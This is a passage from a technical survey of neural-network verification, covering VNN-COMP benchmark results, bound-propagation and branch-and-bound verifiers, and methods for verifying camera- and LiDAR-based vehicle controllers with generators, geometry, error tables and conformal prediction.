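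Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved benchmark problems is essentially the same as in 2025. The most notable change was in JuliaReach, whose developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries and cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Controllers without sensors

The restriction to smooth activation functions has largely gone. Going by the network descriptions in the competition report and in the CORA paper, at least seven of the twelve benchmarks include a ReLU controller, and the tools handle most of them in seconds. (Some tools still have the restriction. RINO, another tool in the 2023 comparison, accepts only differentiable functions, as Verisig 2.0 does.)

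The restriction to fully connected layers has also weakened, at least in principle. The library that CROWN-Reach uses to bound networks accepts general architectures, including residual blocks and user-defined operations. Sasaki and colleagues say its bounds can scale to very large networks. The competition did not test this in a closed loop, because none of its controllers has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. The racing car's controller takes 21 laser distances as input, more than any controller in the competition.

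None of the twelve benchmarks includes a camera or a LiDAR. The controllers receive positions, speeds and angles as if sensors measured them perfectly, so the benchmarks have almost no observation model, the part that required most of the work in the racing-car proofs. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that there is no established way to describe mathematically the range of images a system might encounter.

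## Verifiers that accept image networks in isolation

Open-loop verification of an image network needs only a set of input images, not a mathematical model of everything a camera might see. The set is usually one photograph and all slightly altered versions of it. The goal is to prove local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every image in the set. Verifiers can do this for convolutional networks and even small transformers.

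### What a certificate for one image covers

Suppose a network gives each class j a score f_j and chooses the class with the highest score. It correctly assigns the photograph x₀ to class c. A certificate of local robustness is a proof that

for every image x with |x_i − x₀_i| ≤ ε in every position i, and for every other class j, f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0.

The difference between the two scores is the margin. A network with 100 classes has 99 margins, and the verifier must show that all of them stay positive.

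A common choice for ε is 1/255. Cameras usually store colour values as levels from 0 to 255, and the network receives them scaled to between 0 and 1, so 1/255 is one level. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶. That is too many to test, but the certificate covers all of them, including any constructed by an attacker who knows the whole network.

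All of these images look the same to a person, though, and most changes that matter on a road are much larger:

- **A shifted viewpoint.** Suppose the edge of a traffic sign separates a pixel at level 50 from one at level 200. Moving the image sideways by a tenth of a pixel mixes a tenth of each pixel's neighbour into it, which changes the value at the edge by 15 levels. The certificate covers a shift of at most 1/150 of a pixel.
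- **Rain.** A drop on the lens can change the pixels behind it by dozens of levels. The certificate allows a change at every pixel, but only by one level.
- **An unseen object.** A pedestrian who steps into the picture replaces hundreds of pixels. The result is a different photograph and needs its own certificate.

Certifying more photographs does not help much with this, because each certificate covers only a tiny box in the space of images. Even with ten thousand certificates, the next frame from a moving car will almost certainly lie outside all of the boxes.

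### Bounding the margin from the output backwards

α,β-CROWN, which CROWN-Reach uses to bound controllers, came first in the 2025 and 2026 open-loop competitions. It bounds the margin by a linear function of the pixels, which it finds by working backwards from the output. An example with one pixel and two ReLU neurons shows how. Let x be the change in the pixel, between −2 and 2 levels, and let the margin be

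m = 1.2 + 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1).

The true minimum of m is 0.2, at x = 0, so the network is robust. Interval arithmetic cannot show this because it bounds the first neuron between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 3, then combines the worst case of each to get m ≥ −1.8.

Linear bound propagation replaces each neuron by one of the two lines that CROWN-Reach uses. The first neuron increases the margin, so the tool takes its lower line, s·x, with a slope s from 0 to 1. The second neuron reduces the margin, so the tool takes its upper line. The input lies between −1 and 3, as in the earlier example, so this line is 0.75(x + 1) + 0.75. Substituting both lines gives

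m ≥ (2s − 0.75)x − 0.3.

With s = 0, the bound is again −1.8. With s = 0.375, the terms in x cancel and the bound rises to −0.3. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, and the α in its name refers to these slopes. In a deeper network, it repeats the substitution layer by layer until the bound is written only in terms of the pixels.

Convolutions fit into this without unrolling. The small filter in the earlier example turned four pixels into py₁ + qy₂, py₂ + qy₃ and py₃ + qy₄. If the bound so far multiplies these outputs by c₁, c₂ and c₃, then the coefficients of the four pixels are

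pc₁, qc₁ + pc₂, qc₂ + pc₃ and qc₃.

This step again slides a small filter along a row, but the row now contains coefficients. For the layer with 16 filters on a 32×32 image, it takes about 440,000 multiplications, while the unrolled matrix has 50 million entries. Training software uses the same operation to compute gradients, so fast versions for graphics processors already exist.

To draw the lines, the tool needs the input range of every hidden neuron. Running a backward pass for each of these neurons can take much longer in total than the passes for the final margins.

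### Splitting into cases

The bound of −0.3 leaves the example undecided. Branch and bound splits the problem at the kink of one neuron and bounds each case separately:

- If x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x. The second neuron's input is at least 1, so it outputs x + 1. The margin is exactly x + 0.2, which is at least 0.2.
- If x ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0. The second neuron's input now lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line is 0.5(x + 1) + 0.5. The margin is at least 0.2 − 0.5x, which is also at least 0.2.

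Both cases are positive, which completes the proof. In a real network, a condition such as "this neuron's input is positive" combines many pixels, so it does not simply shorten one pixel's range. α,β-CROWN adds the condition to the linear bound with a multiplier, the β in its name, and tunes the multiplier along with the slopes.

Each split can double the number of cases, so the tools differ mainly in how they limit that number and how fast they process each case. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of neuron states cannot occur, it rules out every other case containing that combination. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, bounds the network with zonotopes. It splits the input range on small problems and the ReLU neurons on large ones.

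This method handles ReLU more easily than smooth activation functions, the reverse of Verisig. One split makes a ReLU neuron exactly linear, whereas repeatedly splitting a smooth curve reduces the error without eliminating it. For example, on the range from −1 to 1, the lowest horizontal line above x² is 1, which is off by 1 at zero. After a split at zero, the lines −x and x are off by at most 0.25.

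GenBaB, an extension of α,β-CROWN, applies branch and bound to nonlinear functions other than ReLU, including the products and exponentials in a transformer. It can therefore keep improving a bound when splitting only ReLUs would not help, but it lacks the guarantee of an eventual answer that PyRAT's developers claim for ReLU networks.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. One deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, gives an idea of how much splitting achieves. It uses the same library of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN but never splits. It found nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182) but far fewer proofs (544 against 1,982). Some of the difference comes from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

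### Sets of images and videos

NNV works forwards instead. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe its latest version, which represents a set of images as an ImageStar, a star set whose centre and directions are images:

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, with Pα ≤ q.

The centre c is the original image, and Pα ≤ q represents the linear inequalities. A convolution acts on c and each v_i as it would on any image, so this method does not need the unrolled matrix either.

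How many numbers the verifier must store depends on the number of directions. The set needs only one direction if the whole picture gets lighter or darker by the same amount, but 3,072 if all 3,072 values can change independently. After the layer with 16 filters, each direction has 16,384 values, so the set holds about 50 million numbers, as many as the unrolled matrix. The backward method avoids this because it starts from a few margins.

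A VolumeStar adds time as a dimension, so c becomes a video and each v_i a change that can span several frames. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on a classifier for four-frame videos of handwritten digits. NNV3 proved robustness for seven of ten videos at each size (1/255, 2/255 and 3/255), in about 36 seconds per video, and was inconclusive on the other three.

The table below gives the kinds of network that NNV3 supports, as Tumlin and colleagues list them:

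| Part of the network | Supported |
|---|---|
| Image and video layers | Ordinary, transposed, dilated and three-dimensional convolutions; max and average pooling; max unpooling |
| Other layers | Fully connected, batch normalisation, neural differential equations, two kinds of graph layer |
| Activation functions | ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, and two functions that are linear up to a limit and constant beyond it |
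| Not yet supported | Attention and autoregressive networks |

A verifier can support every layer in a network and still fail to prove a property of it. On a small residual network for handwritten digits, NNV3 certified all 25 test images even at 8/255. On OVAL21, a set of 30 problems with convolutional networks, it found ten counterexamples and no proofs.

### How many image problems the tools solve

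*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* has separate results for each benchmark. Six of the benchmarks concern changes to the pixels of photographs:

| Benchmark | Network | Input values | Permitted change | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Two residual networks, 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | Small, every pixel | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | Residual network, 3.6 million parameters | 9,408 | Small, every pixel | 200 |
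| VGG-16 | Convolutional network, 138 million parameters | 150,528 | From one pixel to all | 18 |
| Vision transformer | Two transformers, 68,000 and 76,000 parameters | 3,072 | 1/255, every pixel | 200 |
| YOLO | Object detector, much reduced | 8,112 | Small, every pixel | 72 |
| Traffic signs | Three convolutional networks with binary weights | 2,700 to 12,288 | 1 to 15 levels, every pixel | 45 |

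A tool solves a problem by finding either a proof or a counterexample. These are the percentages solved in the main count. A dash means that the report lists no result:

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | NNV | CORA | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 43.0 | 95.0 | 5.0 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 87.5 | 76.5 | 51.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | – |
| VGG-16 | 100 | – | 77.8 | 5.6 | – | 83.3 |
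| Vision transformer | 62.5 | 33.5 | 41.5 | – | – | – |
| YOLO | 84.7 | 72.2 | 55.6 | 98.6 | – | – |
| Traffic signs | 95.6 | – | – | – | – | – |

Most of the dashes are for benchmarks that the developers had not entered. nnenum skipped the residual networks, the transformers and YOLO. CORA entered only the two residual-network benchmarks. NeuralSAT skipped VGG-16 and the traffic signs, and NNV skipped the transformers and the traffic signs. PyRAT entered every benchmark, so its dash for the traffic signs probably means that it solved none of those problems.

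NNV's 95% on CIFAR-100 cannot be correct. NNV reported 190 of the 200 images as robust, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29. These add up to 219, so their results must conflict on at least 19 images. The organisers also published a second count, with a small tolerance for rounding, in which they marked exactly 19 of NNV's answers as wrong.

The VGG-16 results suggest that the number of parameters is not the main obstacle. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, more than the 79.9 million in the driving network *AutoE2E*, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems, 17 of them with proofs. However, the first layer of VGG-16 has about 3.2 million outputs, compared with 200 million for *AutoE2E*, and in some of the problems only a single pixel changes.

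The transformers, by contrast, have only two or three layers and divide the image into 4 or 16 patches, compared with 1,024 for a 512×512 image. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, removing the division that caused such loose bounds. The team also removed images that simple linear bounds could already certify, so α,β-CROWN's 125 proofs show the value of its more advanced methods.

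For YOLO, the same team defined the property on the network's raw output, before non-maximum suppression, the step that reduces overlapping boxes to one. The verifier therefore doesn't have to handle the order of the boxes. It must prove that at least one box still finds the original object with enough confidence. A detector could satisfy this property and still report a second object that isn't there.

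The traffic-sign results are the most worrying for driving. The best of the three networks classifies 96% of German signs correctly. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 problems and proved none of them. Nine of the 45 use the smallest change, presumably one level out of 255, so at least seven of those nine have a counterexample.

### Better training and wrong proofs

Networks trained to be robust are easier to certify but less accurate. A benchmark proposed in 2026 uses six convolutional networks whose training objective includes bounds on the margin. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

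Ladner and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the standard network for 2/255 classifies 83.5% of images correctly and is provably robust on 66.0%. At 8/255, accuracy falls to about 57% and the provably robust share to about 35%.

A wider version of the 2/255 network is slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 60.3% of the images. The wider network may be no less robust, because the difference comes from timeouts, which rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. For each network, about 11% of the images were correctly classified but neither certified nor timed out, so they must have counterexamples.

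Verifiers also make mistakes, and only some of these mistakes show up as contradictions between tools. SoundnessBench tests for them using problems with counterexamples that are hard to find. In 2025, all 50 of its problems had a counterexample, so every claimed proof was wrong. NeuralSAT claimed 12 proofs and CORA claimed 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers had designed the benchmark.

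In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA. These counts include cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but failed to supply it. PyRAT and NNV had no incorrect results. Neither did Vibecheck, which took second place, even though its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

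α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the main-track problems that year, vibecheck 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. These totals are not a good measure of progress on images, because nearly a third of the problems concern the classification of sentences.

### Changes other than pixel noise

A common reply to the objection about viewpoints and weather is that the permitted changes can be described by a few parameters instead of a range of values for every pixel. If a formula or a second network can turn those parameters into a changed image, the verifier can put it in front of the classifier and analyse both together.

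Brightness is the simplest case. Adding the same amount b to every pixel of an image x₀ gives x₀ + b·(1, 1, …, 1), which is linear in b. The verifier has one unknown instead of thousands, so it can handle much larger changes. Rotation is harder because each new pixel blends several old ones, and the angle determines which ones.

Two benchmarks from 2025 test changes of this kind. The first uses shear, which slants a handwritten digit. A generative network takes the original digit and a few numbers that describe the slant, and produces the slanted image, which a classifier then has to recognise. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each solved all 72 problems, proving 65 and finding counterexamples to 7. PyRAT solved all but one, and NNV solved 75%.

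The second benchmark, MetaRoom, is closer to a robot's situation. A convolutional network has to recognise one of 20 kinds of object while a camera moves forward or turns slightly in a room. The benchmark's developers used a dense three-dimensional scan of the room to compute how much each pixel can change during the movement. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each solved 99 of the 100 problems, CORA 97, NNV 95 and nnenum 51. PyRAT solved all 100 in the main count, but two of its proofs were marked wrong in the count that used a tolerance.

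The movements in MetaRoom are very small, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The F1/10 car, at 2.4 metres per second, covers a hundredth of a millimetre in about four millionths of a second. The movements are this small partly because the benchmark gives the verifier a separate range for each pixel, which ignores that all the pixels depend on the same movement. The MILP method would have had the same problem with the racing car's laser distances.

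Generative networks can represent much larger changes. In the cGAN benchmark, one network generates a picture of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for the vehicle's distance and four for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate is close to the intended distance or find a counterexample. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, but three tools solved all 21 problems, nine with proofs and twelve with counterexamples.

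A proof of this kind covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce rain or pedestrians, no choice of the five numbers will add them. The method lets a verifier cover larger changes, but someone still has to specify those changes in advance and show that real images match the specification.

### Guarantees from sampling

NNV3 also has a mode that works for any architecture, because it only needs to run the network on samples. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns errors on held-out samples into a bound that holds with a stated probability. The main steps are:

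1. Draw random images from the permitted set and fit a simpler model that imitates the network on them.
2. Compute the set of outputs that the simpler model can produce.
3. Draw new images, measure how far the simpler model is from the network on each, and sort these errors.
4. Enlarge the computed set by one of the largest errors.

If the enlarged set contains no forbidden output, NNV3 reports that the property holds. Tumlin and colleagues tried this on three of the 72 YOLO problems, each with a change of 1/255. All three passed, in 111 to 132 seconds.

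The guarantee is that, with at least 99.9% confidence over the choice of samples, a new random image has at least a 99.9% chance of giving an output inside the set. Suppose the method enlarges the set by the largest of m sampled errors. Coverage is then below 99.9% only if all m samples come from the 99.9% of images with the smallest errors, which has probability 0.999ᵐ. Bringing that probability below 0.001 takes 6,905 samples. Using the second-largest error instead takes 9,230, the number Tumlin and colleagues used.

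This guarantee is much weaker than local robustness because it applies to random images, not the worst one. Suppose an output adds up the changes in all 8,112 input values of the YOLO network, each between −1 and 1 level. The sum can reach 8,112. If the changes are drawn independently and uniformly, they mostly cancel out, and the sum has a standard deviation of 52. About 99.9% of samples stay within 171 of zero, so a bound from sampling can be valid even though an attacker could produce a sum more than forty times as large.

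Something like this may have happened with CIFAR-100 in 2025. NNV already had a conformal mode, and an image with a rare counterexample would easily pass a test on random samples. A 99.9% guarantee may be good enough for sensor noise, which is close to random. It is much less suitable for a tilted camera or a dirty lens, which changes many pixels in the same way.

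## Verifying a vehicle that steers by camera

Some current tools can bound a convolutional network and combine the result with a plant. To use one on a car that steers by camera, you still have to tell it which images the camera can produce in each state. The loop is

x_new = f(x, h(p(x))),

where x is the state of the car, p is the camera, h turns an image into a command, and f is the plant. Engineers know f from physics and h from training. Nobody has a complete formula for p, because an image depends on every surface, light and object in front of the lens. For the racing car's LiDAR in an empty hallway, four formulas were enough.

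Giving each pixel its own range, as the MetaRoom benchmark does, is a poor substitute for the set of images the camera can record. The ranges form a box that contains mostly impossible images, and those that can occur lie on a thin surface inside it. A 96×96 greyscale image has 9,216 pixel values, but if only the car's position and heading vary, three numbers determine all of them.

Some researchers have tried to describe that surface with trained networks and with geometry. Others leave out the images and describe only the perception network's errors.

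### A network in place of the camera

For aircraft taxiing, Katz and colleagues (2022) replaced the camera with a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), whose generator produces an image from the aircraft's state and a few random numbers. During training, a second network is trained to distinguish these images from the training images, and the generator improves until that becomes difficult. The generator's output feeds directly into the controller, so the two form a single network that computes a command from a few inputs. A verifier can analyse this network in a loop with the plant.

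The random numbers, called latent variables, add variation that the state does not determine. The verifier must cover their whole range at every step, which makes the set of images much larger. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore removed them in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. Their generator, a "deterministic world model", computes a 96×96 image from the state alone.

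They trained it to generate images that resemble the real ones, especially at the pixels that influence the controller, and that make the controller give nearly the same commands as the real images do. They found the influential pixels by blanking out small patches of the image and measuring how much the command changed.

The controllers have two convolutional layers and ReLU activations, so Verisig could not have accepted them. The team used linear bound propagation on the generator and controller together, computed a box around the next states, and repeated this for 20 steps. One of the four test systems is a car in the driving simulator CARLA that brakes behind a stopped vehicle. It must not hit the vehicle and must end up no more than 3.5 metres away. For each set of starting states, the verifier returns an interval for the margin by which the system meets its requirement. If the interval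 contains zero, the question stays open, so narrow intervals are better:

| System | Error in the command, cGAN | Error, world model | Width of the margin interval, cGAN | Width, world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.064 | 0.014 | 0.963 | 0.014 |
| Mountain Car | 0.311 | 0.018 | 0.322 | 0.173 |
| Pendulum | 0.020 | 0.013 | 1.533 | 0.793 |
| Braking car | 0.123 | 0.025 | 1.832 | 0.477 |

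The world model does better on every system, but it represents less variation because, without random numbers, it produces only one image for each state. That is reasonable for a simple simulator, but on a road the same position looks different at noon and at dusk. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may perform poorly with large lighting changes and cluttered backgrounds.

The images also caused most of the loss of precision. On average, bounding the generator and controller caused between 67% and 78% of the excess in the computed sets, depending on the system, and the plant caused the rest. When the braking car's brake strength and base deceleration were also uncertain, the best method still left 56% of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds.

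The main weakness is that the proofs apply to the loop with the generator, not the loop with the camera. The team compared the two loops in simulation from 20 starting states. For the braking car, they differed on average by about 4.5% of each state variable's range. Nobody has proved a limit on how large the difference can get. The generator is also fitted to one controller. When the team gave the command error a very large weight in training, the images got much worse but the commands still matched, so a different controller might react quite differently to the same images.

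Waite and colleagues, who proved the racing car safe with reflected rays, split the sensor into a clean model and a learned noise model, so the images still vary, but in known ways rather than through unexplained random numbers. In their version of Mountain Car, one network generates a 20×30 image from the car's position, and further networks change its contrast or blur it by amounts that are inputs with stated ranges. All these networks are fully connected with tanh activations because the team verified them with Verisig.

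The proofs cover every amount of blur and contrast in those ranges. Those for blur alone took about four years of processor time (2,057 pieces at an average of 17 hours each), even though the images had only 600 pixels.

Blur changes gradually with the car's position, so a network can learn it easily. A missing LiDAR ray, however, makes a reading jump, for example from 1 metre to 5. Because a neural network is continuous, one trained to generate such readings would also produce the values in between, and the verifier would have to account for them all. Waite and colleagues instead trained a classifier that determines for each ray whether to replace the correct reading with the maximum.

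They trained it on all 115 recorded drives and had no separate test set. The version in the proof got every ray right in 87% of the scans. For some scans, the controller's response to the modelled scan differed from its response to the real one by the full steering range of 30 degrees. The team also simulated four of the old controllers with this noise model and no network to restore the missing rays:

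| Controller | Safe runs on the track | Safe runs in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64, no. 3 | 80% | 88% |
| TD3 64, no. 2 | 90% | 92% |
| TD3 128, no. 2 | 90% | 98% |
| DDPG 128, no. 3 | 0% | 29% |

The model correctly identified the worst controller but overestimated how well all four would perform. Each controller had only ten runs on the track, so the first three differences could be due to chance. The last difference is harder to attribute to chance, and it involves the controller for which an accurate model would matter most.

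Generators are also useful for open-loop proofs. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, compress images from a driving simulator into short lists of numbers and group these lists by the correct steering command. They then connect the generator, which turns the numbers back into images, to the controller and use α,β-CROWN to check, for example, that the controller steers left across the whole "left turn" region.

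### Calculating the image from geometry

Some of what a camera records follows a formula. In the simplest camera model, a point Z metres ahead and X metres to the side appears F·X/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where F is the focal length in pixels. If F is 500 and the car moves 1 cm sideways, the edge of a pole 10 metres ahead shifts by half a pixel. If the pole has a brightness of 50 and the background 200, a pixel at the edge can change by 75 levels. The edge of a pole 50 metres ahead shifts by only a tenth of a pixel.

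All these changes depend on one unknown, the car's sideways position, and a verifier that has the formula can use this.

NNLander-VeriF, a framework by Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) for aircraft that land by camera, derives constraints on the image from a continuous range of camera positions. It allows only one kind of change to the picture, a rotation combined with a shift. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, extended the geometric approach to scenes in which several objects move differently. Each step of their method has four parts:

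1. Convert the range of states into a range of movements for each object.
2. For each object, compute a lower and an upper bound on every pixel, both linear in the movement.
3. Place the objects over the background and bound the complete image.
4. Bound the controller's command for these images, and then the next state.

The third part uses a formula from computer graphics. If an object covers a share α of a pixel, the pixel's value is

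α · object + (1 − α) · background.

For the pole, the pixel value is 200 − 150α. If α lies between two linear functions of the car's position, so does the pixel value. A second object adds products of two coverages, which need further linear bounds. Acrobot, one of the test systems, has two arms, with the second hanging from the end of the first. The second arm's image therefore rotates with its own angle and shifts with the first arm's angle.

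Estornell and colleagues tested the method on Acrobot, CartPole and Pendulum, with colour images of up to 100×100 pixels and fully connected controllers with six layers. At the largest size, bounding the images for one step took 26 seconds for Acrobot, 17 for CartPole and 4 for Pendulum. A 100×100 image has 100 times as many pixels as a 10×10 image, but bounding it took only 11 times as long for Acrobot and 7 times as long for CartPole.

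The computed sets stayed useful for several steps, far fewer than the 500 steps in the competition's CartPole problem. Each step starts from a new box around the previous set, so the wrapping effect enlarges the sets, as it did in the toy loop. The bounds also tended to be looser for larger images, though this may be partly because each image size had its own controller.

This proof is sound for the scene as described, whereas a proof with a trained generator leaves a gap between the learned image and the correct one. But someone has to list every object and specify how its picture changes with the state. That is easy for two arms on a plain background but harder for a street with shadows, reflections and pedestrians whose shape changes as they walk. Estornell and colleagues consider the method well suited to simulators and say that real vehicles would need a further guarantee linking the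 simulator to reality.

### Contracts and tables of errors

You can avoid modelling images altogether if you know enough about the perception network's answers. Take the toy car at distance x from the centre line again, but let the controller receive an estimate with an error e. Its command is −0.5(x + e), so

x_new = 0.5x − 0.5e.

Suppose the error is never more than 10 cm. If the car starts within 10 cm of the centre line, its next distance from the line is at most 5 + 5 = 10 cm, so it stays within 10 cm forever. The assumption about the error is a contract. It allows the proof to leave out the camera and the perception network, so a tool such as Verisig can handle the rest of the loop, provided the controller is a small smooth network.

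The hard part is now to show that the perception network satisfies the contract, which requires knowing which images it will receive. Watson and colleagues also point out that, although contracts can guarantee safety when they hold, they provide no measure of how safe the system is when they are violated.

Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replaced the contract with probabilities, using the taxiing aircraft and Boeing's TaxiNet as their example. Watson and colleagues refined the method by treating different conditions separately. They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into a finite number of states and counted how often TaxiNet gave each answer in each state. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. For dark images in which the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, it gave the correct state 499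 times and one particular wrong heading 621 times.

Dividing each count by the total for its state gives a probability a(y | s) of the answer y in state s. The controller g turns the answer into a command, and the plant f turns the state and command into the next state. The probability of moving from s to s′ is therefore

P(s, s′) = the sum of a(y | s) over all answers y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′.

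This is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one and chance. Multiplying the matrix P by itself gives the probabilities after several steps. The team added a state for "too far from the centre line" that the aircraft can enter but never leave. They then computed the highest probability of ending up there, given at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead:

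| Lighting for two periods of 20 steps | Probability of going too far off |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Chosen at random at every step | 30.7% |

The preparation took about 80 seconds because the method does not analyze TaxiNet's internals. It would work equally well for a much larger network or a transformer. The team also derived a rule for journeys whose order of conditions is unknown. If the probability of failure in each period is at most ε, the probability of a failure at any point in k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is 26% for ten periods with ε = 3%. The rule requires a condition on the starting probabilities that holds again after each period the aircraft completes safely.

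The main weakness is the assumption that errors are independent from one image to the next. If a network is wrong in one image out of ten and its errors are independent, the probability of five errors in a row is 1 in 100,000. But if one tyre mark on the taxiway causes the error and stays in view for five images, the probability could be as high as 1 in 10. The last row of the table also shows that a model in which the light changes at random from step to step gives a single figure that is far too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Separate tables solve this for lighting, but only because the team knew to divide the images that way. The probabilities are also estimated from a limited number of images, with no allowance for sampling error.

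### What a guarantee per step loses over a drive

A statistical bound on the perception error can replace the contract without requiring a table of every answer. Suppose the error exceeds this bound with probability 0.01 at any given step. The racing car makes 70 steering decisions in seven seconds, and the proof is valid only if the bound holds for all of them, because one large error can push the car out of the computed set.

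The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Here the sum is 70 × 0.01 = 0.70, so the guaranteed probability for the whole drive is only 0.30. It falls to zero after 100 steps, or ten seconds.

The true probability of a drive without any failure depends on how the failures are distributed:

| How the failures occur | Drives with no failure in 70 steps |
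|---|---|
| Never more than one in the same drive | 30% |
| Independently at each step | 49% |
| All in the same 1% of drives | 99% |

All three cases have a failure rate of 0.01 at every step, so testing steps one at a time cannot distinguish them. Consecutive images are very similar, so real failures probably cluster and the true figure is probably well above 30%. Proving that requires examining whole drives.

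Conformal prediction can bound the perception error over a whole drive. The team records N drives and keeps only the largest perception error from each. It sorts these N numbers and, for a 95% guarantee, uses the one in position 0.95 × (N + 1), rounded up, as the bound. With 99 drives, that is the 95th smallest. If the next drive is like the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it stays within the bound with probability at least 95%. When it does, all 70 errors in that drive are within the bound.

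Calibrating on whole drives also needs less data. With the union bound, a 95% guarantee over 70 steps allows each step a failure probability of 0.05/70, or 1 in 1,400. Conformal prediction needs at least 1,399 drives to give a finite bound at that level, compared with 19 when calibrating on whole drives.

The drawback is that the camera's largest error anywhere on the drive sets the bound for every step. If the camera is accurate to 2 cm on the straight but only to 30 cm near a corner, the verifier has to assume an error of up to 30 cm everywhere.

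### Bounds that depend on where the car is

An earlier method dealt with this by letting the bound vary with time. But the error often depends more on the car's position than on the time, and two cars that start at different points reach the corner at different times. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, therefore let it vary with the state:

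1. Divide the states into regions, using one set of recorded drives.
2. In a second set of drives, find the largest error that each drive has within each region.
3. Compute a conformal bound for each region, with failure probabilities that add up to 5%.
4. Give these bounds to Verisig, which allows any error up to the bound of the region the car is in.

The third step also uses a union bound, but over regions instead of time steps. With seven regions, each is allowed a failure probability of about 0.7%, whether the drive lasts 70 steps or 700. The fourth step adds no risk, since Verisig's sets contain the true trajectory whenever the error bounds hold.

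The team chose the regions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly changes the best candidates. The algorithm gives more weight to regions that the car often visits and to errors early in the drive, because early errors have more time to grow.

The first test was Mountain Car with a camera. A convolutional ReLU network estimated the car's position from a 400×600 image, and a small smooth network chose the thrust. Only the second network went into Verisig. Geng and colleagues recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps, used 500 to choose the regions and 1,500 to compute the bounds, and kept 2,000 for testing. The widths below are for the computed sets, so smaller is better:

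| Method | Total width over 90 steps | Largest width at one step | Hours | Test runs within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.8 | 0.46 | 116 | 95.1% |
| 3 regions | 6.1 | 0.20 | 100 | 95.3% |
| 4 regions | 5.3 | 0.17 | 107 | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.4 | 0.12 | 256 | 95.2% |
| Best bounds that vary with time | 5.5 | 0.18 | 48 | 94.2% |

With seven regions, the total width was 21% smaller than with the best time-based bounds, but verification took more than five times as long. When a computed set crosses the border between two regions, Verisig has to follow both cases, which never happens with a bound that depends only on time.

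The second test used the racing car with a different controller from the earlier proofs. A convolutional network and a filter estimated the car's deviation from its planned path from 21 LiDAR rays, and the controller then steered fully left or fully right depending on the sign of the estimate. The advantage almost disappeared in this test. The total area of the computed sets was 2.456 square metres with nine regions and 2.469 with the best time-based bounds, although the paper describes its sets as significantly smaller in both tests. The guaranteed distance from the walls was about 21 cm, compared with 20 cm, and neither would meet the 30 cm requirement of the original racing-car study.

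The choice between left and right caused most of the branching in this test, as the discrete commands did in the quadrotor problem. Geng and colleagues limited the number of branches by merging similar ones into one set that contains them all. With at most 25 branches per step, verification took 49 hours and guaranteed a distance of 9 cm. With at most 100, it took 109 hours and guaranteed 21 cm. Raising the limit to 500 increased the time to 336 hours but did not increase the distance.

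### What the recorded drives have to represent

The argument about the ranking works only if the new drive is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the drives is equally likely. This strong assumption fails if the lens gets a little dirtier every week, because later drives then tend to have larger errors.

The controller has to stay the same too, because it determines where the car goes and therefore what the camera records. A team that retrained it would have to record new drives. The starting positions must also come from the same distribution as before. In the Mountain Car test, Geng and colleagues drew them at random from an interval, so the 95% applies to a random start. The perception error could still exceed the bound every time the car starts in some small part of that interval. The original Verisig proofs rule out failure from every start in the set, as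 long as their model is correct.

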